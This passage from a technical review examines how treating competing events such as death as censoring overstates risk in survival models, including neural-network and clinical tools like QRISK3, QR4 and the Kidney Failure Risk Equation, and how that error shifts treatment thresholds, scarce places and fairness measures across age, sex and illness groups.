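Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett tested their theory on simulated people, whose true hazards they knew. They generated 25 datasets of 30,000 people, each person with ten characteristics and belonging to one of two groups of about equal size. The two groups differed in the average values of two characteristics and in how the characteristics affected the hazards. For each person, they drew the time of the first event from the sum of the two hazards, then drew its type with probabilities equal to each hazard's share of that sum. They also censored some people at times unrelated to either event.

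The team compared four models, the simplest of which was Fine–Gray, a regression that links covariates directly to absolute risk. It assumes that each covariate multiplies a version of the hazard (the subdistribution hazard) by the same factor at all times. The other three, NeuralFG, DeepHit and DeSurv, were neural networks. DeepHit divides time into intervals and predicts the type of the first event and the interval in which it will occur. DeSurv calculates the risk by solving a differential equation numerically.

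They fitted every model twice, once with the competing events in the data and once with those events recoded as censored. For Fine–Gray, the recoded version is an ordinary Cox model. The relative difference between the two predictions should match the probability in Theorem 1, and the difference between the groups should match the theoretical gap. The table gives the root mean squared error for each comparison across the datasets. An error of 0.01 corresponds to one percentage point of relative overstatement.

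| Model | Overstatement, median event time | Overstatement, last event time | Group gap, median event time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine–Gray | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.191 |
| NeuralFG | 0.059 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| DeepHit | 0.130 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| DeSurv | 0.159 | 0.024 | 0.091 |

By the last event time, recoding competing events as censored had inflated the predictions of all four models, including the neural networks, and the inflation matched the theorem to within 2.4 points. The match was looser at the median event time. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett attribute this to the low risks early on, because dividing one small number by another gives unstable results. They found an effect in the same direction for older patients in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town.

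The group gap was harder to reproduce. At the last event time, DeSurv came closest, with an error of 0.022. Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett conclude that the flexible networks capture group differences better than Fine–Gray does, and suggest that its proportionality assumption limits it. DeepHit does not fit this pattern. Its error at the last event time was 0.119, compared with 0.076 for Fine–Gray, a difference more than twice the reported sampling error. At the median time, it was only slightly better than Fine–Gray. The cause might be DeepHit's coarse division of time into 15 intervals or its extra training penalty for incorrect ranking, but the simulation does not separate their effects.

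These errors measure how far the difference between two versions of a model is from the correct difference, not how close either version came to the true risk. Both versions could be wrong about a person's risk and still differ by the right amount. Fine–Gray and Cox best matched the overall overstatement, even though both use weighted sums of the characteristics, which cannot reproduce the curved relationships in the simulated hazards.

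The simulation also cannot test the independence assumption, because the program drew first events from the hazards and never specified what would have happened afterwards. Because each person's two hazards rise at the same pace, the simulated data also include no case where competing events cluster early and events of interest late, or the reverse. The results are good evidence that flexible models have the same error, but weaker evidence of how large the gap between groups would be in other data.

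### Training objective and network design

If the error comes from what a model learns to estimate, the choice of loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) should matter more than the choice of network design. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, October 2026) offers indirect evidence. The benchmark tests every combination of four network designs and three loss functions on ten tabular datasets with competing events and ten without.

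They scored each model by the integrated Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, averaged over people and time. They expressed this as a proportional improvement on giving everybody the Aalen–Johansen estimate. On the data with competing events, the median spread was 0.053 between the best and worst loss and 0.027 between the best and worst network. On the single-event data, it was 0.072 for the loss and 0.086 for the network, so the network mattered slightly more there.

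The advantage of the loss function exceeded that of the network in six of the eight competing-event datasets for which Alberge and colleagues give both figures. The exceptions were the Framingham data and a set of intensive care records. The best loss function models absolute risk directly and gives extra weight to people still under observation to represent those lost to censoring. Replacing DeepHit's own loss function with this one, while keeping its network unchanged, raised the median improvement from 0.12 to 0.26.

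All three losses use the type of each person's first event, however, so the benchmark has no naive version to compare them with. The spread of 0.053 is a difference between ways of accounting for competing events, and the effect of ignoring them could be larger or smaller. The benchmark supports the general point that a better network does not make up for an ill-suited objective, but it has no results by demographic group, so it does not show how much of the gap between groups a better objective would close.

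Neither choice had a visible effect on the C-index. Tuning the models trained with DeepHit's loss to maximize the C-index instead of the Brier score raised the C-index by a median of 0.0018 but worsened the Brier score by 0.0117. Comparing these models on ranking alone would have suggested that the loss makes no difference.

Including competing events does not guarantee correct risks either. Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026), in *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, averaged the predictions of recent competing-event models over breast cancer patients and found that the averages differed from the Aalen–Johansen estimate, which well-calibrated predictions should match. If a model's average prediction is wrong for the whole population, it must be wrong for at least one group within it.

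### Models that cannot tell the groups apart

A competing-event model can have the right average and still be wrong for both groups. Suppose the model includes deaths from other causes, but none of its covariates distinguishes the lower-mortality group from the higher-mortality one. Its best single prediction for everyone is then about 15.8%, the average of the two groups' risks of 17.3% and 14.4%. The table compares this prediction with the other possibilities. A positive error means the prediction is too high.

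| Are competing deaths coded as censored? | Can the model tell the groups apart? | Prediction, lower mortality | Prediction, higher mortality | Error, lower mortality | Error, higher mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 18.1% | 18.1% | +0.85 points | +3.74 points |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 18.1% | +0.85 points | +3.74 points |
| No | No | 15.8% | 15.8% | −1.45 points | +1.45 points |
| No | Yes | 17.3% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

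Accounting for the deaths removes the average error of 2.3 points, but if the model has no information about the groups, the difference between their errors stays the same. Any model that gives both groups the same prediction has errors that differ by 2.9 points, because the groups' true risks differ by that much. The correction makes the prediction for the lower-mortality group worse, moving it from 0.85 points too high to 1.45 points too low.

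When the groups differ in size, the error is larger for the smaller group. If the higher-mortality group makes up a fifth of the population, the model predicts 16.7% for everyone, which is 0.6 points too low for the majority and 2.3 points too high for the minority.

The simulations could not reveal this problem because the models received each person's group as an input. Even without that input, the two characteristics whose averages differed would have identified the right group about 98% of the time. Real risk models often have much less information, particularly when their developers chose the covariates for a single-event model. For example, a past cancer diagnosis may barely change the hazard of a heart attack while greatly raising the chance of dying of something else. A developer who keeps only the variables that predict heart attacks would drop the diagnosis, and later switching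 to a competing-event model would not restore it.

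## When does the error change a decision, and who is harmed?

Doctors, lenders and employers often compare a predicted risk with a threshold, and treat, refuse or flag everyone above it. An overstated risk changes what happens to a person only if it puts them above the threshold when an accurate prediction would not.

### Crossing a threshold

For both groups in the previous section, the naive model predicts a ten-year heart attack risk of 18.1%. The absolute risks are 17.3% in the lower-mortality group and 14.4% in the higher-mortality group. With a threshold of 15%, the model flags both groups, although only the lower-mortality group's absolute risk is above the threshold. With a threshold of 10% or 20%, the error changes no decision, because each group's predicted and absolute risks are on the same side of the threshold.

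In general, the error changes the decision for someone with characteristics x when the threshold τ falls between the two estimates:

F₁(x) < τ ≤ N(x).

The naive estimate N is never below the absolute risk F₁, so the error can only add flags. How much it harms a group depends on how many members are flagged only because of the error. Since F₁ = N(1 − R), where R is the relative overstatement, these are the people whose naive estimate lies between the decision threshold τ and τ/(1 − R).

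Suppose each group has 1,000 members whose heart attack hazards are spread evenly from 0 to 0.04 a year, with the same competing hazards as before (0.01 in the lower-mortality group and 0.05 in the higher-mortality group). At a 15% threshold, the model wrongly flags 22 people in the lower-mortality group, with naive estimates between 15.0% and 15.7%, and 117 in the higher-mortality group, with naive estimates between 15.0% and 18.9%.

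In British data, how far a competing-risk model reduces statin recommendations depends on the treatment threshold. QRISK3, the formula that English guidelines recommend for predicting cardiovascular disease, censors deaths from other causes. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, compared it with a Fine–Gray model that also includes a score for other illnesses. With the new model, 19% fewer women would be recommended statins at a 20% threshold, but only 9% fewer at 10% and 7% fewer at 7.5%. For men, the reductions were 15%, 5% and 4%. The two models ranked women almost equally well, with C-indices of 0.864 and 0.863. Refitting the model and adding the illness score must also have contributed to the change, because the new model moved some people above the thresholds, which correcting for competing deaths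 cannot do by itself.

The error is unlikely to change many decisions when the threshold is far below most people's risk. In *Stroke risk in older British men*, Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues (2022) applied QRISK3's 10% threshold to men aged 60 to 79, and it flagged about 97% of those who did not later have a stroke. Correcting the predictions would probably have changed few of these decisions.

### The cost of a wrong flag

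Suppose a treatment costs c in side effects, money and trouble, and brings a benefit b to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack. It is worthwhile for people whose risk is above τ = c/b. Treating someone whose absolute risk is lower than that causes a loss of

c − bF₁ = c(1 − F₁/τ).

Because a wrongly flagged person has a naive estimate of at least τ, this loss is at most R × c. With a threshold of 15%, the loss for someone whose absolute risk is 14.4% is only 4% of the treatment's cost.

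The average wrong flag wastes about 2% of the treatment's cost in the lower-mortality group and 10% in the higher-mortality group. Across 1,000 people in each group, the total loss is equivalent to half a treatment in the lower-mortality group and twelve treatments in the higher-mortality group. The relative overstatement is only about four times as large in the higher-mortality group, but the loss is more than twenty times as large because greater overstatement increases both the number of wrong flags and the average loss from each.

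*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found small losses of this kind from a different error, leaving race out of a diabetes model. The model without race was badly miscalibrated. For example, about 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes. Yet adding race left the screening recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian patients and for at least 93% of every other group. If a screening costs $100, adding race was worth about $1.50 per person. Small losses can still affect many people. In a similar comparison, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) estimates that a model without race would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they could expect to benefit.

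The reassuring part of this argument holds only if the threshold is the point where harms and benefits balance. A guideline committee that chose its threshold for another reason, such as a budget, cannot assume that people near it have little at stake. The argument also assumes that the benefit is the same for everyone. Avoiding a heart attack may be worth less to someone who is likely to die soon of something else, in which case the formula underestimates how much a wrong flag harms the higher-mortality group.

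### A fixed number of places

When places are scarce, only the order of the predictions matters. The naive model overstates risk more for people who are more likely to have a competing event, which moves them up the list and others down. If it overstated everyone's risk by the same proportion, the same people would get places as under accurate predictions.

Suppose a heart attack prevention programme has 400 places for the 2,000 people in the two groups. The groups have the same heart attack hazards, so the naive model gives 200 places to each. Ranking people by absolute risk gives a different result:

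| Ranking by | Places, lower mortality | Places, higher mortality | Heart attacks expected among participants, lower mortality | Heart attacks expected among participants, higher mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 200 | 200 | 58 | 48 |
| Absolute risk | 283 | 117 | 79 | 29 |

The heart attack counts are the numbers expected over ten years among people given places if the programme had no effect, so they measure how well each ranking finds people who need it. The error moves 83 places from the lower-mortality group to the higher-mortality group. The total count falls only from 108 to 106, because the people who gain and lose places have similar risks. But the count falls by 21 in the lower-mortality group and rises by 19 in the higher-mortality group.

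Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues found the same pattern in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) when they capped lung cancer screening at 3% of a British cohort. Their efficient ways of allocating the scans differed in overall benefit by at most the equivalent of 0.8 healthy people per 10,000, but the difference was 4.2 for the most deprived fifth of the cohort. Scarcity also raises the stakes for each person, because those who miss out may be far above the point where treatment is worthwhile. Coots and colleagues estimate that if only the riskiest half of Americans could be screened, including race would help minorities about ten times as much.

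Checking the C-index separately in each group would not reveal the shift in places, because in the example both rankings put the members of each group in the right order and the mistake lies only in how the two lists are merged. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this, the group-conditional concordance index. It uses pairs with one person from each group and measures how often the model gives the higher risk to the one who has the event first, separately for pairs where that person belongs to group a and to group b. Raising all of group a's predictions improves the first figure and worsens the second. The paper's definition assumes that everyone eventually has the event, so an auditor has to count people with a competing event as never having it, or the audit will contain the same mistake as the model.

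### What a flag brings

The same overstatement of risk can help or harm a group, depending on what happens to people with high scores. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish decisions where the person being scored wants an accurate prediction from "polar" decisions, where that person always wants a high score or always a low one.

A patient deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate prediction. The naive model overestimates risk, which leads to unnecessary prescriptions in both groups, and more of them in the group with more competing events. Correcting the error harms neither group, because neither benefits from it. When a high score helps a candidate get a scarce benefit, the group with more competing events gets places that would otherwise go to the other group. When a high score leads an employer or a lender to reject an applicant, people want a low score,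 and the same group suffers more unwarranted refusals.

### Which fairness measures reveal the error

The table compares the two groups of 1,000 at a 15% threshold, using four of the many proposed measures of whether a model treats groups equally. It lists the lower-mortality group first.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Naive estimates | Absolute risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Share who have the event, among people with the same prediction | 17.3% and 14.4%, at a prediction of 18.1% | Equal at every prediction |
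| False-positive rate | Share flagged, among people who do not have the event | 54.8% and 55.6% | 52.5% and 43.8% |
| False-negative rate | Share not flagged, among people who have the event | 17.8% and 17.7% | 19.7% and 29.0% |
| Predictive parity | Share who have the event, among people flagged | 23.2% and 19.4% | 23.5% and 20.9% |

The error is clear from calibration, but the false-positive and false-negative rates are misleading because they are almost equal across groups under the naive model and unequal under the correct one. An auditor who looked only at these rates would conclude that correcting the model had made it unfair.

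Equal predictive performance is a broader standard. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, take it to mean similar calibration and discrimination across groups. The naive model fails on calibration, though its discrimination within each group may hardly change. Jeanselme and colleagues base their gap in relative overstatement on the same standard.

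The measures disagree because the two groups have different event rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that they are tied together by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the share of the group who have the event, PPV is the share of flagged people who have it, and FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. If p differs between groups and PPV does not, at least one of the error rates has to differ.

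A similar conflict affects the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers a calibrated model that gives the same average score, y, to people who have the event in either group, and the same average score, x, to those who do not. In a calibrated model the average score in a group equals its event rate, so

x(1 − p) + yp = p.

This can hold for two different values of p only if x = 0 and y = 1, so the model must predict perfectly. Petersen and colleagues point out that people often read too much into this result. Scores can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates.

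Competing events alone can create the conflict. The two groups here have different heart attack rates, 16.8% and 14.0%, only because more members of one group die of something else first.

Measures of how places are shared can also make the wrong model look better. Petersen and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that a group's share of places should match its share of events. The lower-mortality group has 55% of the heart attacks. It gets 50% of the 400 places under the naive ranking and 71% under the correct one, so the naive ranking comes closer to meeting the rule.

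### Gaps in error and gaps in outcomes

A gap in error is a difference in how wrong a model is about two groups, whereas a gap in outcomes is a difference in what happens to them, such as how many fall ill. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues connect the two with a measure of each group's health after people act on a model:

1 − p + (e/n) × [TP − FP × τ/(1 − τ)].

Here p is the share of the group who would have the event without treatment, e is the proportion of events that treatment prevents, n is the group's size, and TP and FP are the numbers of people correctly and incorrectly flagged. The part before the plus sign is the group's health without the model, and the rest is what the model adds. A model therefore narrows the gap in outcomes if it adds more for the group that starts out worse off.

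It follows that the effect of the naive error depends on which group that is and on what a flag brings, provided that enough people are near the threshold:

| What a flag brings | Group with more competing events starts worse off | Group with more competing events starts better off |
|---|---|---|
| Needless treatment or a refusal | Gap widens | Gap narrows, because this group is harmed more |
| A scarce benefit | Gap narrows, at the other group's expense | Gap widens |

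Which group starts worse off can depend on which outcome is measured. In the example, the higher-mortality group has more deaths but fewer heart attacks, and without the programme the gap in heart attacks is 28 per 1,000. If the programme prevents a quarter of participants' heart attacks, the gap falls to 25 under the naive ranking and to 15 under the correct one. But under the correct ranking the programme prevents only seven heart attacks in the higher-mortality group, compared with twelve under the naive one. Deciding whether that is just requires a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the risk estimates.

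A narrower gap is not always an improvement. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated a diabetes prevention programme that enrolled a random 5% of people, the gap between the white and Asian groups shrank, but both groups ended up worse off than with no programme.

A smaller gap in error also does not always change outcomes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide which feverish young children to test for a urinary infection. Its developers removed race as a predictor and added two others, which brought the detection rates for Black and other children closer together. The new version changed the testing recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, but the average value of the outcomes, estimated from their costs, stayed almost the same. The estimated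 difference in that value between the two groups fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007. Anderson and colleagues treat this as no improvement because the change was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily have missed a real improvement.

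## How large is the error in medical risk tools, by age, sex and illness?

In studies of real patients, the overstatement ranges from about 6% of the predicted risk for heart disease in people under 50 to about 40% for kidney failure in people aged 80 and over. Age makes a much larger difference than sex. Serious illness can matter as much as age, because it also raises the chance of dying of something else first.

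### The Framingham experiment

Jeanselme and colleagues tested their theory on 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, whose data underlie a widely used ten-year heart risk score. They predicted cardiovascular disease from measurements at each person's first examination and treated death from other causes as the competing event. Follow-up lasted more than 20 years. The table shows which event came first.

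| Group | People | Cardiovascular disease | Death from another cause | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 2,393 | 17.7% | 11.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 and over | 2,041 | 36.0% | 25.6% | 38.4% |
| Women | 2,490 | 18.9% | 16.8% | 64.3% |
| Men | 1,944 | 35.3% | 18.9% | 45.8% |

For cardiovascular disease in the older group, the paper's text gives 40.0% and its table gives 36.0%. Only the 36.0% is consistent with the totals for men and women.

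These shares are enough for a rough estimate of the overstatement. If the hazards of the two events keep the same ratio to each other throughout follow-up, the naive estimate is

N = 1 − Sᵃ, with a = F₁/(F₁ + F₂),

where F₁ is the share of people who have the event of interest, F₂ the share who have the competing event and S the share who have neither. For people aged 50 and over, this gives a naive estimate of 43%, compared with an absolute risk of 36%, so the relative overstatement is 16%. It is 6% for people under 50, 11% for men and 9% for women.

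Jeanselme and colleagues did not calculate these figures. They trained each of the four models from their simulations twice, once treating deaths as competing events and once as censoring. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the patients into five parts and testing each model on the part left out of its training. Each cell of the table gives two Brier scores (lower is better), first for the version that accounts for deaths and then for the version that censors them.

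| Model | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralFG | 0.019 / 0.032 | 0.042 / 0.044 | 0.077 / 0.077 |
| DeSurv | 0.029 / 0.026 | 0.046 / 0.059 | 0.098 / 0.138 |
| DeepHit | 0.020 / 0.023 | 0.045 / 0.048 | 0.081 / 0.085 |
| Fine–Gray / Cox | 0.034 / 0.033 | 0.054 / 0.053 | 0.085 / 0.084 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that accounting for deaths consistently improves the neural networks. Most of the scores support this, but accounting for deaths made DeSurv worse at one year and did not improve NeuralFG at ten. Fine–Gray scored 0.001 worse than Cox at every horizon, a difference well below the standard deviations across the five parts (0.004 to 0.007).

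They then compared groups using NeuralFG, the most accurate model. A negative number means that accounting for deaths improved the five-year score.

| Group | Change in five-year Brier score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| 50 and over | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Women | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| Men | −0.004 | 0.003 |

For people aged 50 and over, the change was −0.022 at one year (standard deviation 0.011) and −0.001 at ten years (0.003). The gap in scores between the age groups narrowed by 0.017 at one year (0.009), 0.002 at five years (0.004) and 0.001 at ten years (0.002). The ten-year results, which matter most for statin decisions, are therefore too uncertain to show a difference by age.

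### Why the Brier score barely moves

The Brier score is a poor tool for detecting this error. If a person's true absolute risk is F and the model predicts N, the overstatement worsens the expected score by

(N − F)².

The Brier score squares errors, so small ones barely change it. If both hazards were constant over 20 years in the older Framingham group, the naive ten-year risk would be about two percentage points too high, which would add only 0.0005 to the Brier score. An experiment with a standard deviation of 0.003 could not detect that increase.

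This is probably also why Cox and Fine–Gray scored about the same. Even a perfect correction would hardly have changed the score. Jeanselme and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the rigid assumptions of both models, which may have contributed.

Deaths from other causes cannot explain the large improvement at one year. A change of 0.022 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points, but about 94% of the first events in the first year were cardiovascular, and with constant hazards the overstatement for the older group would be about 0.03 points. The two versions of the network must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how well they fitted the first few months.

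Brier scores also depend on how common the event is. If a model gives everyone the group's average risk p, its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.15 for a risk of 18% and 0.23 for a risk of 36%. The same proportional improvement therefore looks larger among older people and men. Jeanselme and colleagues attribute the larger change for men to their higher death rate from other causes, although they note that the difference (18.9% against 16.8%) is not statistically significant. Men's rate of cardiovascular disease was nearly twice women's, which alone would make their error larger in percentage points.

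### Treatment decisions in Framingham

Jeanselme and colleagues also counted how many people over 40 would get cholesterol-lowering drugs under a US recommendation to treat those with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. Accounting for deaths with NeuralFG spared 1.8% of the population unnecessary treatment but raised the share who were at risk but untreated by 0.2%. That rise was about the same in both sexes, while the extra overtreatment from censoring deaths was 3.5 times larger in men than in women.

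"Overtreated" here means someone would get the drug but did not go on to have cardiovascular disease. Even with a perfect model, nine of every ten people treated at exactly 10% risk would be overtreated. Any change that moves people from just above the threshold to just below it will appear to prevent a lot of overtreatment.

The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the 0.2% is a share of the whole population or of the people who had cardiovascular disease. If both percentages are shares of the whole population, the people who lost treatment had an event rate of 0.2/(1.8 + 0.2), or 10%. That is also the treatment threshold, where benefits and harms are supposed to balance, so the correction brought no clear net gain. If the 0.2% is instead a share of the people who had cardiovascular disease, far fewer cases were missed and the gain was real.

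Based on the outcome shares, the model overstated risk over the whole follow-up by only a slightly larger percentage for men than for women, so the ratio of 3.5 does not mean that it overstated men's risk 3.5 times as much. More men probably had predicted risks close to 10%, where a small error can change a decision.

### QRISK3 and its possible replacements

British studies are hundreds of times larger. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted separate Cox models for men and women to the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84. *Cancer history as a predictor in cardiovascular risk scores*, a study of cancer survivors, used Kaplan–Meier curves that censor people at death to match QRISK3's approach.

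The size of the error depends heavily on age. In British primary care records with a median follow-up of five years, 0.4% of women and 0.5% of men aged 25 to 44 died of a non-cardiovascular cause. Among people aged 75 to 84, the figures were 20.1% and 19.6%. The rates differed far less between the sexes than between the age groups.

Livingstone and colleagues developed CRISK, a Fine–Gray model with the same predictors as QRISK3, from the records of 1.94 million people. They tested it on another 968,000 people by comparing its predictions with Aalen–Johansen estimates. A second version, CRISK-CCI, adds a score for illnesses other than cardiovascular disease.

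For older women, QRISK3 overpredicted risk, CRISK overpredicted it modestly and CRISK-CCI was very accurate. For older men, QRISK3 overpredicted throughout, while CRISK and CRISK-CCI were accurate at lower predicted risks but overpredicted at higher ones. Among people with other illnesses, QRISK3 overpredicted most and CRISK-CCI least. CRISK also accounted for deaths, but it lacked the illness score, which helps predict who is likely to die.

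None of the models ranked the oldest patients well. The C-index for women aged 75 to 84 was 0.613 with QRISK3 and 0.616 with CRISK-CCI, compared with about 0.86 for women of all ages. For men of that age, adding the illness score lowered the C-index from 0.594 with CRISK to 0.570 with CRISK-CCI.

CRISK-CCI's effect on treatment differed by sex and threshold. Livingstone and colleagues assumed that statins prevent a quarter of cardiovascular events and worked out how many people would need treatment to prevent one event.

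| Group and threshold | Needed with QRISK3 | Needed with CRISK-CCI |
|---|---|---|
| Women, 10% | 36.1 | 34.2 |
| Women, 20% | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| Men, 10% | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| Men, 20% | 26.5 | 27.1 |

At the 10% threshold, CRISK-CCI recommended statins for 6,796 fewer women, and the women it selected had 307 fewer events. On the same assumption, treating the extra women would have prevented one event for every 89 treated, which is much less efficient than treating the rest. CRISK-CCI did worse for men at the 20% threshold. It recommended statins for 7,252 fewer men, but the men it selected had 1,225 fewer events. Treating the extra men would have prevented one event for every 24 treated, which is better than the average under either model.

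The comparison also mixes the effect of competing deaths with other changes. QRISK3's records begin in 1998 and CRISK's in 2004, and cardiovascular disease became less common over the period. The women whom CRISK-CCI moved above the 10% threshold were younger on average than those it moved below (58 against 63) and twice as likely to smoke (40% against 20%). QRISK3 overpredicts risk for older people even when the observed risk is also calculated by censoring deaths, so competing deaths cannot explain the whole excess.

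### Separating competing deaths from newer data

QR4, a proposed successor to QRISK3, allows a cleaner comparison. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, developed it from the records of 9.98 million adults. QR4 accounts for deaths from other causes and adds new predictors, including several cancers, chronic lung disease and Down syndrome. For comparison, they also built Model A, which uses QRISK3's predictors and the new data but ignores competing deaths.

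They counted how many of 3.25 million people in a separate English group would move across the 10% threshold if doctors switched to QR4.

| Switch to QR4 from | Moved below 10% | Moved above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 81,146 | 3,554 |
| Model A | 12,791 | 4,068 |

Replacing QRISK3 with QR4 moves 81,146 people below the threshold. Replacing Model A, which refits the old predictors to newer data, with QR4 moves only 12,791, about a sixth as many, so most of the reduction comes from the refitting. Accounting for competing deaths doesn't explain all of the 12,791, because QR4's extra predictors also changed some people's predicted risks.

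These 12,791 people make up 0.4% of the group, but the group's average age was only 39, and most people that young are far below the threshold whichever model a doctor uses. The share would be larger among people in their sixties and seventies. The people who moved below the threshold after the switch from QRISK3 were 60.5 years old on average, and those who moved above it were 52.4.

Hippisley-Cox and colleagues found that QR4's predictions matched observed risks closely in England, while QRISK3's were too high among people at highest risk. But the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.00 for QRISK3 and 0.87 for QR4 among English women. An analysis that weighed correct treatment against unnecessary treatment gave QR4 only a slight advantage over both QRISK3 and Model A.

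Livingstone and colleagues cite another British study, in which QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, overestimated ten-year heart disease risk by a modest 2.2% on average in people over 65. They also cite a study of New Zealanders aged 65 and over (Cooper, Wells and Mehta, 2021), in which a competing-risk model was generally better calibrated than standard Cox models.

Refitting a model can completely hide the effect of correcting for competing deaths. Livingstone and colleagues describe a study in which a competing-risk model moved more older Americans into higher risk categories than into lower ones, but did the opposite for Europeans. If everything else stays the same, accounting for deaths can only lower a prediction, so the increases among Americans must have come from other differences between the models.

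### What British guidance recommends

In 2026, the national guideline for England and Wales, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), still recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease. QRISK3 does not account for deaths from other causes, although that age range includes the ages at which such deaths are most common. The latest change logged in NICE's *Update information* (2023), from October 2025, removed a reference to the online version of QRISK3 but did not change the recommended tool.

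NIHR Evidence's *Cardiovascular disease new ways to detect risk and improve outcomes* (July 2025) presented QR4, which it called QRISK4, as the latest version of the calculator, but noted that NICE recommends QRISK3.

NICE warns doctors that risk tools may underestimate risk in some groups, such as people with severe mental illness or autoimmune disorders. It advises them to consider age alone a sign of increased risk in people aged 85 and over, particularly smokers and those with high blood pressure. It also asks doctors to tell patients their absolute ten-year risk, which QRISK3 will tend to overestimate for older patients.

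### Kidney failure in old age

The largest errors in these studies come from the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which estimates a patient's chance of needing dialysis or a transplant within two or five years. *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* tested it on 1,701 patients with advanced kidney disease at a clinic in Ottawa, 1,078 of whom entered early enough for a five-year analysis.

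The table gives the five-year results. The fifth column gives an estimate of the overstatement from the deaths alone, using the same formula as for the Framingham groups. The last column gives the difference between the equation's average prediction and the share of patients whose kidneys failed.

| Age | Patients | Kidney failure | Died first | Expected overstatement | Actual overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
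| Under 60 | 319 | 83% | 7% | 5 points | Not significant |
| 60–69 | 252 | 69% | 13% | 8 points | Not significant |
| 70–79 | 296 | 59% | 25% | 13 points | 10.0 points |
| 80 and over | 211 | 36% | 55% | 27 points | 24.7 points |

For patients aged 80 and over, the equation predicted a five-year risk of about 61%, but only 36% had kidney failure. The overstatement was 40% of the prediction. At two years, the equation overstated the risk by 7.6 percentage points, or 23% of the prediction. Deaths were expected to account for 6.7 points, which suggests that they explain most of the error in the oldest group. In the younger groups, other errors may have offset the effect of deaths. Among patients under 60 with lower predicted risks, the equation predicted too little kidney failure.

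The five-year C-index did not reveal the problem, because it was similar in patients aged 80 and over (0.76) and those under 60 (0.75).

Other studies of kidney disease found the same pattern. *Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* examined people with stage 4 disease, the last stage before kidney failure. Where a standard Cox model predicted a 50% risk of kidney failure within five years, fewer than 30% of those aged 65 and over had it. Competing-risk models correctly moved 17% of the older patients into a different risk category, compared with 5% of younger ones. The share was between 18% and 24% among people with diabetes, cardiovascular disease or a lot of protein in their urine.

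Errors of this size can affect medical care and personal plans. The Ottawa clinic, which prepares patients for dialysis, suggests that doctors refer patients whose predicted two-year risk is above 20%. The Ottawa study notes that some overestimation may be safer than underestimation, which can leave a patient to start dialysis in an emergency. It also suggests that an error below about 5% may not change an individual decision, but the five-year error for the oldest patients was several times larger.

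### Diabetes and cancer

Illness can increase the overstatement even among people of similar age. In *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria*, Feakins, McFadden and colleagues (2018) studied 54,801 British patients with type 2 diabetes, comparing those with albuminuria (protein leaking into the urine, a sign of kidney damage) to those without it. Their average ages were 69 and 67, respectively. Both estimates below come from the same patients over nine years, so newer data or different predictors cannot explain the gap between them.

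| Cause of death | Albuminuria | Naive estimate | Absolute risk | Relative overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | No | 11.1% | 10.2% | 8% |
| Cardiovascular disease | Yes | 21.8% | 18.5% | 15% |
| Cancer | No | 8.0% | 7.2% | 10% |
| Cancer | Yes | 10.7% | 8.6% | 20% |

The relative overstatement is about twice as large in patients with albuminuria as in other patients, which also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. By the naive estimates, patients with albuminuria have a cancer death risk 2.7 points higher, but the real difference is 1.4 points.

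Some illnesses raise the hazard of heart disease but raise the hazard of death from other causes far more. In QR4, a 39-year-old woman with lung cancer has 3.5 times the cardiovascular hazard of a similar woman without it, and about 50 times the hazard of death from other causes. For Down syndrome, the ratios are 3.2 and 18. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues found that the conditions newly added in QR4 mainly increased predicted ten-year risk at younger ages and reduced it at older ages.

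A naive model could therefore assign a higher risk to an older woman with lung cancer than to a healthy woman of the same age, even if the woman with cancer has a lower absolute risk.

### When the competing event is going home

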